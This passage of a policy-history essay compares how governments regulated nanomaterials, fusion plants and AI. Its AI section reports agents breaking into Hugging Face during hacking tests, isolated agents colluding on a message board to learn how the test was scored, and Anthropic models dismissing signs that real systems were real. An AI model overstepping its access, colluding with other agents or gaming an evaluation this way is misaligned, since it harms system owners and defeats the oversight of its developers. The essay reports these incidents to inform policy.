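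France proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a carcinogen when inhaled. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's expert committee recommended the weaker label of "suspected" carcinogen, which the Commission applied to certain powders from October 2021. The label covered particles up to 10 micrometres wide, a hundred times the upper limit of the nanoscale, so it applied to ordinary dust as well as nanomaterials.

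Manufacturers and their customers sued, and in November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification. The central issue was how full the rats' lungs had been. The committee had calculated the volume of dust using the density of single particles, but titanium dioxide particles clump together with gaps between them, so they take up more room. The committee might therefore have underestimated how badly the dust had overloaded the lungs. France and the Commission appealed, and on 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account. The judges did not find that inhaling the powder was safe.

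A separate dispute concerned titanium dioxide, which food manufacturers used under the code E171 to whiten sweets, icing and chewing gum. Usually fewer than half the particles in E171 are nanoscale, so it can fall outside the EU definition of a nanomaterial although it contains many nanoparticles. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority announced that it could no longer consider E171 safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it from food in 2022, 18 years after attention to nanotechnology peaked.

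Health Canada and a joint committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency reviewed much the same evidence and did not recommend a ban. They gave less weight to experiments that used purer or more finely dispersed nanoparticles than people eat. They and the European authority disagreed partly about whether a result for one form of titanium dioxide applies to another, a question the old chemical inventories had avoided by treating all sizes as one substance. They also disagreed about what to do when evidence is incomplete. The European authority would not call the additive safe while a serious doubt remained, whereas Health Canada wanted evidence of harm before restricting it.

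### What happened to the money for safety research

American spending on nanotechnology safety research did not fall when the public lost interest. GAO reported in 2008 that federal agencies spent $37.7 million on it in 2006, or 3 per cent of the national programme. By 2010 they spent $90 million, or about 5 per cent. The programme's total budget peaked that year at $1.913 billion and then fell by 22 per cent to 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). Safety research received $98.9 million in 2015, nearly 7 per cent of the smaller total.

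These figures somewhat overstate the effort. GAO examined 236 projects that agencies had counted as safety research in 2010 and could not confirm that 43 of them were mainly about risks. Some of those 43 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect germs. The National Science Foundation, which funded 20 of the 43, told the auditors that it had counted any project with some relevance to safety.

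In its 2022 budget the government replaced the safety category with a broader one, "responsible development", which also includes ethical and social research. The table shows spending in both categories. The total for 2020 leaves out $1.4 billion from one agency, almost all of it for the pandemic.

| Fiscal year | Safety research (to 2015) or responsible development (from 2020) | Whole programme | Share |
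|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7 million | $1.3 billion | 3% |
| 2010 | $90 million | $1.9 billion | 5% |
| 2015 | $98.9 million | $1.49 billion | 6.6% |
| 2020 | $98.0 million | $2.03 billion | 4.8% |
| 2023 | $52.9 million | $2.16 billion | 2.4% |
| 2024 | $53.9 million | $2.25 billion | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $49.1 million | $2.12 billion | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | $15.5 million | $1.45 billion | 1.1% |

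Part of the drop after 2020 came from reclassifying spending. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's budget report for 2022 put all $14 million of the Food and Drug Administration's 2020 nanotechnology spending under responsible development. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024) put only $1.1 million of the agency's 2023 spending there and moved most of the rest to other categories. But the National Science Foundation's spending on responsible development also fell, from $50.6 million to $15.1 million, while its total nanotechnology spending fell by only about a quarter. That looks more like a real change in priorities, though some of it may also be relabelling.

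Excitement persisted inside government, and President Biden requested a record $2.2 billion for nanotechnology in 2025, including $53.1 million for responsible development. President Trump requested $1.45 billion for 2026. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) shows that funding for responsible development would fall by 68 per cent from the 2025 estimate and funding for the whole programme by 32 per cent. NIOSH's nanotechnology funding, $8 million in 2025, would drop to zero, while military spending on nanotechnology would rise. These are proposals, and Congress decides what agencies can spend. The proposed cuts were not based on any discovery that nanomaterials were safe, and the same document called this research "critical to maintaining public confidence".

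Some of the work this money paid for is still useful. Researchers had to invent methods for finding and measuring tiny particles in soil, water and living tissue, and they now use those methods to study plastic fragments, wildfire smoke and fumes from 3D printers. NIOSH scientists adapted a method for examining carbon nanotubes to identify nanoplastics extracted from human organs. The methods have proved useful beyond the hazards that first justified funding them, since few people in 2004 were worried about plastic particles in the brain.

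### Too late, or good enough?

The case that oversight came too late and was too weak rests mainly on what governments did not know. Nanomaterials were in sunscreens and tyres before the first toxicology results made headlines, yet it took the EPA until 2017 to require companies to report what they were making. If one of those materials had been as dangerous as asbestos, officials would have had no list of the factories that used it. Agencies in the National Nanotechnology Initiative spent over $1.3 billion on safety research between 2005 and 2021, but the initiative concedes in its review of that work that "many questions from 2011 remain incompletely answered".

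Those who think the hazards proved manageable can point out that nobody has linked a large outbreak of disease to engineered nanomaterials. In 2009 doctors in Beijing reported severe lung damage in seven female workers who had sprayed a coating that contained nanoparticles. Two of them died. But the women had worked in a closed, unventilated room and breathed other chemicals, so the particles may not have been the cause. Many nanomaterials are also embedded in solid products, where people are unlikely to inhale them.

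Research also helped to separate the more dangerous materials from the rest. In 2013 NIOSH recommended a very strict limit of one microgram per cubic metre for carbon nanotubes in workplace air. The following year the World Health Organization's cancer agency listed one type of long, rigid nanotube as possibly carcinogenic and found too little evidence to classify the others. A moratorium on all nanomaterials would have made no such distinction. Also in 2013, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had organised tests of the most common nanomaterials, advised its members that they could adapt their existing chemicals laws rather than write entirely new ones.

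The good safety record of nanomaterials is weaker evidence than it seems. Diseases caused by asbestos usually appear 20 to 50 years after exposure, and companies began making carbon nanotubes in quantity only in the 2000s, so any similar diseases might not have appeared yet. A moderate rise in a common illness is also hard to detect without knowing who was exposed, so the lack of reporting makes both harm and safety harder to show. It is fair to conclude that nanomaterials have not caused an obvious disaster, and that research identified some hazards in time for employers to act. France's experience suggests that governments could also have required basic reporting a decade earlier at modest cost.

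Inflated expectations explain only part of the delay. Officials hoped for large economic benefits and did not want to frighten people away from a whole field, which made a voluntary scheme attractive. But the 1976 law made it hard to require tests of any chemical. Until Congress amended it in 2016, the EPA generally had to show that a substance might be dangerous, or that exposure was substantial, before it could order a company to test it, and it often could not show this without the tests. The EPA's proposals also spent years with the White House budget office. By then few voters or journalists were asking about nanotechnology, so officials faced little political pressure to act faster.

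## Fusion, 1958–2026: decades without a regime, then rules written for an industry not yet built

Nanomaterials were on sale for years before governments made rules for them, but the United States and Britain decided how to license fusion plants before anyone had built one. For the half-century before that, hardly anyone had thought fusion needed a licensing system, because the plants always seemed decades away.

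### No runaway reaction, but tritium and neutrons

Most fusion plant designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into helium and release a fast neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius and stay together long enough to react. Some designers use magnets to hold this hot gas, or plasma, away from the walls. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so that it fuses before it flies apart.

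In a fission reactor, each split nucleus releases neutrons that can split others, and operators have to control this chain reaction. Fusion has no chain reaction. If the magnets, heating or fuel supply fails, the plasma cools and the reaction stops by itself. In the proposed American rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), the NRC also expects that fusion machines will not need emergency cooling after shutdown, unlike the fission reactors whose cooling systems had worried the AEC.

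Fusion plants would still contain a good deal of radioactive material. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years. Its radiation is too weak to pass through skin, but people can drink or inhale it when it becomes part of water. It also seeps through hot metal. Neutrons make the surrounding structure radioactive, and the plasma wears its walls into radioactive dust. Designers therefore most need to prevent tritium and dust from escaping.

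### ZETA and the receding power plant

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists seemed to have made substantial progress. At the Harwell laboratory they had passed a strong electric current through deuterium in a ring-shaped machine called ZETA, and it had given off neutrons, as fusion would. John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas, and newspaper reports raised the prospect of limitless power from sea water.

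Harwell's own physicists then measured the neutrons more carefully and found that their energy depended on their direction. This meant that electric fields in the unstable gas had accelerated a few nuclei into others, while the gas as a whole was far too cool for a power plant. Harwell withdrew the claim in May. Cockcroft had been too certain even given what was known in January, because the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov had warned an audience at Harwell in 1956 that such machines could produce misleading neutrons.

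Later dates slipped too. In 1980 the US Congress set a goal of running a demonstration plant around the year 2000, but funding fell and nobody built one. When seven partners agreed in 2006 to build ITER, a large experimental machine in France, they expected its first plasma in 2016. Under a plan announced in 2024, research will start in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Some of the early forecasts were reasonable. American planners in 1976 gave several dates, each for a different budget, and warned that with too little money there might never be a power plant. Congress then spent less than even the slower schedules required, but people remembered the dates without the budgets they depended on.

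The drafters of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 chose a broad legal definition partly so that the AEC could regulate fusion, as NRC commissioner David Wright pointed out in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-23-0001*. But there was no commercial plant to license, and the government oversaw its own experiments. *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026), a history by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, describes how the Department of Energy regulated the main test reactor at Princeton, which held no more than 5 grams of tritium. In 2009 the NRC's commissioners declared that they had authority over commercial fusion, then told their staff to wait until its arrival was more predictable. The delay did no harm, since no company had a machine that could endanger the public.

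### Private money and a successful shot

Expectations rose again when private investors arrived. In late 2021 Helion, a company in Washington State, raised $500 million and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in Massachusetts, raised $1.8 billion. Some of this confidence had a technical basis, since new superconductors allowed much stronger magnets and so smaller machines. By mid-2025 fusion companies around the world had raised nearly $10 billion, according to their trade association.

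On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, built mainly for research on nuclear weapons, fired lasers carrying 2.05 megajoules of energy at a pellet of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules from the fusion. No laboratory had previously got more energy from fusion than it delivered to the fuel. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly 100 times what the fusion produced. The result confirmed the physics of one method without bringing a power plant much closer, and most of the private companies were using other methods. Five months later Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

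The push for new rules began before the laser result. In January 2019, Congress had ordered the NRC to write rules for advanced reactors, including fusion, by the end of 2027, and the commissioners had asked their staff for options in 2020. The staff delivered their paper three weeks after the laboratory announced its success, and still recommended the more cautious of the two courses the commissioners were seriously considering.

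### Three ways to license a fusion plant

In January 2023, the NRC staff offered three options for regulating fusion plants. The first was to treat them as "utilization facilities", the legal category for fission reactors. The second was to use the rules for by-product material, which cover radioactive substances in hospitals, factories and laboratories, including those made by particle accelerators. The staff recommended the third, a hybrid in which the NRC would start with the by-product rules, then write criteria for deciding which designs were hazardous enough to need reactor-style regulation.

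The outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose predecessors had doubted the Lake Erie reactor in 1956, also wanted the hybrid for larger plants. They explained in a letter to the NRC's chair, *Draft SECY White Paper on Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022), that reactor rules might overregulate many machines, while the by-product rules might not be rigorous enough for a full-sized plant. They also thought that if the NRC kept adding requirements to the by-product rules as the technology grew, it could end up with a patchwork resembling the reactor rules it had tried to avoid.

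The five commissioners unanimously chose the by-product rules on 13 April 2023. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2023) shows that four of them marked their ballots both "approved" and "disapproved", presumably because they were rejecting their staff's recommendation. Wright argued that reactor rules would reduce risk only slightly, given how the staff expected fusion machines to behave. The commissioners asked the staff to advise them if a future design proved substantially more hazardous.

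Congress put the choice into law in July 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which classifies radioactive material from a fusion machine as by-product material and, for this purpose, treats fusion machines as a type of particle accelerator. The Act also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy. Congress had created the NRC to separate safety from promotion, and this requirement slightly weakened that separation.

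### What an applicant would have to show

The NRC published its proposed rule on 26 February 2026. It covers "near-term" machines, which are defined by their characteristics rather than by a date. They contain no uranium or plutonium that could sustain a chain reaction, need engineered systems to keep the fusion going, and stop without intervention when something goes wrong. They need no active cooling after shutdown, and a credible accident should expose a person outside the site to only a low dose of radiation, for example less than 1 rem, or about three years of natural background. The staff based this list on the approaches that companies were then developing, including machines that use other fuels.

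A company would have to describe the machine in general terms and list the radioactive materials it would use or produce, with their quantities. It would also have to submit its operating and emergency procedures, training, maintenance programme, safety organisation and method of tracking radioactive material. In most cases it would also need an environmental report. Unlike the builder of a fission reactor, it would not have to submit the complete design for the regulator to check independently. CATF notes that regulators could still attach any licence condition they thought safety required.

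A plant with less than 20,000 curies (about 2 grams) of unsealed tritium would not have to analyze releases beyond the site or plan a response to them. Above that amount, the company would have to either show that nobody outside the site would receive more than 1 rem or prepare an emergency plan.

States would do most of the licensing. Forty of them have agreements with the NRC to regulate by-product material, but no state may license a fission reactor. In March 2023 a committee of state radiation officials endorsed the by-product option, which stood to give their agencies authority over a new industry. World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026) reports that Washington's health department granted Helion two licences in June 2026 for its planned power plant, Orion, and that Helion described them as the world's first approvals to build and operate a fusion power plant.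 Tennessee adopted its own fusion regulations the same month. On 31 August it licensed Type One Energy, which intends to build a prototype and then a 400-megawatt plant on the site of a former coal station, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026).

These states acted before the federal rule was final. The NRC stopped taking comments on 27 May 2026 and still had only a proposal at the start of September. It has until 31 December 2027 to finish the rule.

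### Britain's exemption

Britain's Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants of any size from the nuclear site licence that fission plants need. The Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive will regulate fusion in England, as they already did for the large experimental machine at Culham, near Oxford. This exclusion is firmer than the American one, because the NRC's commissioners asked to hear about more hazardous designs.

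For its main safety judgement, the British government relied on a 2021 assessment by the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which concluded that even the upper limit of the radiological hazard from any proposed fusion plant would be well below that of a fission plant. The authority is also the country's main fusion developer, and a company it set up is planning a prototype power plant called STEP for around 2040. Unlike the AEC, the authority does not license plants, but it had the most to gain from a favourable assessment.

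American supporters of fusion then used Britain's decision to argue for light rules at home. In February 2023, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to the NRC on behalf of the Fusion Caucus that uncertainty could drive companies and investors to other countries (Fusion Caucus, 2023). Officials in the 1950s had made a similar argument about losing a race to Britain.

### How much tritium is a lot?

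The critics' main objection is that a power plant would hold far more tritium than the machines for which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted the by-product rules. Those machines held little tritium, and their structures became only slightly radioactive. The committee gave less than 10 grams in active use as an example. A power plant would consume about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, or 150 grams a day, for each gigawatt of heat it produced, and would have to make its own supply by surrounding the plasma with lithium. The table compares the quantities that regulators and developers have discussed.

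| Tritium | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Proposed US threshold for a release analysis or emergency plan | 2 g |
| Maximum on site at the Princeton test reactor | 5 g |
| Safeguards committee's example of a low inventory | under 10 g |
| Largest release that would not call for evacuation, according to the committee | 50 g |
| Companies' estimates for planned US machines | 500 to 1,000 g |
| Maximum expected at ITER | 4,000 g |

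The companies' estimates are 50 to 100 times the safeguards committee's example. The comparison is slightly unfair, because some of a plant's tritium would be in storage, where it is less likely to escape, and designers can divide the rest among separate systems so that a single accident cannot release it all. But states' experience of regulating laboratory machines safely, which the NRC says spans more than 25 years, is weak evidence about plants with hundreds of times as much tritium.

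The amounts are also hard to track. *The Fusion Framework*, a comment on the proposal from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, supports using the by-product rules but criticises fixed inventory thresholds. A plant would continually make tritium, burn it, recycle it and lose some into its walls, so the total on any day would be partly an estimate. The NRC acknowledges the difficulty and would let operators calculate the amount.

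### Heat, waste and weapons

The safeguards committee also disputed the claim about cooling. After shutdown, radioactive decay would go on heating a fusion plant's structure at between 0.01 and 1 megawatt per cubic metre, compared with 0.5 to 1 in ordinary fission reactors. The highest fusion values occur in the armour facing the plasma, and most of the structure would produce much less. Whether anything could melt would depend on the design. Engineers therefore have to design a machine that needs no emergency cooling, because the physics does not guarantee one. The lighter rules are based on the assumption that they will succeed, but do not require an independent check of the whole design.

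Fusion would not produce spent fuel, but impurities in ordinary steel could become radioactive enough to exceed the limits for shallow burial. Commissioner Bradley Crowell voted for the by-product rules but called waste an unresolved question in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0001*. The NRC's proposal would let companies send certain fusion waste to existing low-level waste sites, after an assessment of the danger to anyone who might later dig there. The Breakthrough Institute objects that the agency is doing this before a wider revision of its waste rules.

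Crowell also asked whether a fusion machine could make material for bombs. Its neutrons can turn ordinary uranium placed around the plasma into plutonium. In 2012 the Princeton researchers Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston concluded that the risk could be much lower than with fission if designers made the plants easy to inspect. Nuclear weapons also use tritium.

The NRC decided against new export controls, reasoning that existing law already covers fusion equipment and tritium, and that international safeguards would apply automatically if anyone put nuclear material in a machine. Those safeguards help only if the operator declares the material or an inspector finds it. Wright's list of characteristics for a lightly regulated machine had included being hard to adapt for making bomb material. The corresponding list in the 2026 proposal leaves this out.

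### Hazard or hope?

The difference in hazard is a good reason not to apply fission rules wholesale. Fusion machines cannot have a runaway chain reaction, and requirements designed to prevent one would add cost without making anybody safer. NRC staff judged that the machines under consideration were unlikely to pose the kind of danger that defines a utilization facility. Even the safeguards committee, the most sceptical body involved, would have put small machines under the by-product rules.

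Hazard explains the rejection of the hybrid less well, because the hybrid would also have regulated small machines lightly. The dispute was over whether to start writing criteria for large machines. Crowell opposed this because the criteria could create uncertainty that would "unreasonably inhibit" the technology's development and commercialisation. He also had a safety argument, because he believed that the NRC could strengthen the by-product rules as machines grew, though his own staff and the safeguards committee had preferred the hybrid. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC to Regulate Fusion Energy Systems Using Existing Nuclear Materials Licensing Framework* (2023), added that writing the hybrid rules would have taken many more years.

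Companies had pressed for this result. Helion wrote to the NRC in 2022 about classifying fusion devices as particle accelerators, and its general counsel sat on the panel that briefed the commissioners that November. Congress adopted that classification two years later. Pillsbury's *NRC Preliminary White Paper on Nuclear Fusion* notes that the staff listed opposition from most commenters as a drawback of reactor rules. The Fusion Caucus wrote of "virtually unlimited amounts of emissions-free energy" and of companies' plans for pilot plants by the early 2030s, and warned that the hybrid could delay them. This does not prove that lobbying changed any commissioner's vote, but Crowell's own reasons included concern for the industry's schedule, which existed only because of the promised plants.

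### Rules before plants

Deciding early tells investors and engineers which agency they will deal with and what limits they must meet, so they can design for safety from the start. With the Lake Erie reactor, the AEC left the hard decision until after the money was spent. The NRC estimates that its fusion rule will cost around $1 million to put into effect, so little will be lost if fusion disappoints again.

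The disadvantage is that regulators must rely on developers' descriptions of machines that do not yet exist. The safeguards committee warned that without detailed designs or operating experience, nobody could make an informed decision about a complete set of rules. The remedy would be to correct the rules as evidence arrives, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA. In a report to Congress, the NRC (2026) promised new guidance within about a year of the first commercial machine's startup, which it thought could come as early as 2028. But the NIH started with strict rules and loosened them, whereas the NRC may have to tighten its fusion rules against the wishes of companies that have already built plants. The ADVANCE Act could also make it hard to move a large machine out of the by-product category without going back to Congress.

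State agencies will also need expertise that few have. When Congress let states regulate radioactive materials in 1959, it kept reactors under federal control because it doubted that any state could handle such complex safety questions. Most states' radiation staff work on hospitals and industrial equipment. The NRC launched its first fusion training course in December 2025, six months before Washington State licensed Helion's plant. Crowell wanted states to be able to return the regulation of fusion to the NRC if it proved too demanding.

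The NRC has listed milestones for the industry and the action it will take when companies reach each one. It intends to use them to decide when to prepare rules for mass-produced machines, and expects to start work in 2028 on the first step, a system for approving standard designs. Its plan for more dangerous machines is vaguer. The staff must alert the commissioners if they judge that a design's hazards go "sufficiently beyond" those of current designs, but the commissioners did not specify an amount of tritium or decay heat that would require an alert.

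## Artificial intelligence, 2022–2026: rules made while forecasts swung and capabilities rose

Fusion regulators are still waiting for the first commercial machine, but AI regulators have had to write rules for products that millions of people already used and that companies replaced every few months. The field was also known for failed predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. When Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field, scientists were still writing to him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) described the "lamentable failure of such inflated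 predictions". Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows so fast with the size of a problem that faster computers hardly help.

British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had steered Lighthill's supposedly independent review, so disappointment was not the only cause. Galanos (2023), in the University of Edinburgh thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that there was a general "AI winter". Funding disappeared in some places and for some methods, while researchers continued under other names or moved abroad. Geoffrey Hinton, who began a doctorate at Edinburgh around the time of Lighthill's review, took his work on neural networks to North America, where it later became the basis of modern AI. These early swings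 affected grants and careers but not safety rules, which did not yet exist.

### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). No leading laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, had set up a new AI company that month. The scientists who asked for a pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974 were proposing to halt their own experiments, and most of their colleagues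 depended on a single funder. AI companies, by contrast, were competing for customers and investors, and any firm that paused alone could expect to lose both.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. In October President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used.

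On 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental. China and the United States both joined, but China was not in the smaller group of governments that discussed safety testing with ten companies on the second day, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The declaration created no binding rule, but Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models.

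The Future of Life Institute was right that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the largest models, as their developers admitted, but its claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks went further than the evidence. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, collected the doubts of the time. Language models scored well on some tests of knowledge but far below people on tests of abstraction and planning, and some earlier models had done well only by exploiting statistical clues in the questions. Thais feared that exaggerated claims would produce misguided policy. Those test results no longer describe the best models, but officials in 2023 had good reason to take them seriously.

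New evidence and public alarm both shaped the policies of 2023. GPT-4's abilities were new evidence, and alarm spread within weeks of its release. Governments responded mostly by asking for information and building the capacity to test models, steps that would have been useful even if the warnings had proved false.

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and sorted uses of AI by risk. Systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, for instance, count as high-risk. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for the makers of general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to begin over the following three years.

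### From safety to competitiveness

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Participation was much better than in the EPA's voluntary scheme for nanomaterials, but compliance was uneven, and no official could penalise a company for publishing late. In March 2025, for example, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing its safety information.

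President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. At the next summit, held in Paris that February, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, much as Commissioner Libby had warned about nuclear power in 1955. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, which the British government said did too little to address national security. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

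The change in American policy followed an election and a fear of losing a race with China, although no new finding had shown that AI was safer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts prepared for the Paris summit, described growing evidence that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. DeepSeek's success was evidence of how close China was to the United States, but it didn't show how dangerous the models were. Officials relaxed oversight because they expected the technology to be enormously valuable.

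The change was smaller than the speeches suggested. The renamed institutes kept testing models. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping the states from regulating AI. In September California required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier and asked a panel of experts for advice. The panel recommended disclosure and incident reporting, and the legislature largely followed its advice. The law is the period's clearest case of a rule that followed a review of evidence, even though national politics was moving away from regulation.

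### Bubble talk and a postponed law

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had been led to expect. That month newspapers repeated MIT researchers' claim that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The figure came from a few hundred public examples, interviews and survey responses, and the researchers counted a project as a success only if it soon had a measurable effect on the business. In October the Bank of England warned that AI companies' share prices could fall sharply. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found "bubble-like characteristics", including inflated valuations, alongside real technical breakthroughs.

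People often confused the claim that AI shares were overpriced with the claim that AI had stopped improving. The claim about shares was plausible and is still hard to judge, but the claim that progress had stopped was already wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that models scored 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. In August that year Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had expected them to reach only 32 per cent by the end of 2026. Talk of a stall was therefore exaggerated, because it implied much less progress than the evidence supported.

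In November 2025, at the height of this talk, the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, instead of August 2026 and August 2027. The Commission had a practical reason, because the technical standards were late and companies could not easily comply without them. But the heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked for a two-year delay, and the Commission was worried about falling behind the United States and China. The unfinished standards could justify a delay even if the mood had not changed, but they do not explain its length, and the record does not show whether the Commission would have proposed such a long delay in 2023.

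The same amendment also made the law stricter. It banned AI systems that produce fake nude images of real people or child sexual abuse material, effective December 2026. The ban responded to harm that had already happened, as users of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, had created sexualised images of women and children on a large scale at the start of the year.

### Break-ins, bans and delays in 2026

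In 2026 some of the predicted dangers began to occur. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. An August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four cases in which its own models had broken into real systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. It found that they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

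These incidents showed that the largest developers could not reliably confine their own systems. They happened during tests that encouraged the models to hack, however, and were not evidence that AI was about to escape human control for good. Companies changed some practices as a result. In October OpenAI stopped training its frontier models on the live internet, citing "significant risks", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

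In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the field. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the list of traits would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law. The Future of Life Institute had launched a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025, before the break-ins, and more than 134,000 people have signed it. The break-ins gave the bill's sponsors a much better argument for independent testing and stronger security, but the case for a ban still depends on a forecast of what superintelligence would do.

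On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The AI Security Institute, created in response to the alarm of 2023, was by now producing evidence that the government could use. The next day it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). In every completed run, both OpenAI models took over the institute's best-protected simulated company network, although the models' safeguards were switched off and nobody was defending the network. As recently as April, no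 model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

Companies also held models back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. The decision followed test results, but outsiders had to rely on the company's account of them. A later version came out in November.

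Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had evidence from its own tests, but it had also just listed its shares and faced a public argument about whether AI companies wanted to hand control to machines. The effect may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because other work continues in the meantime.

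### Who expected too little

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that most people had underestimated AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

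The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, and OpenAI published the computer-checked proof in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. FrontierMath scores reached 94 per cent the same month, a level Todd had not expected until about 2030.

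Todd has argued publicly since early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and so is not a neutral judge. The list of forecasts is also weighted towards tests that AI developers were trying hard to pass. But it includes Todd's own wrong forecasts, and the numbers are easy to check.

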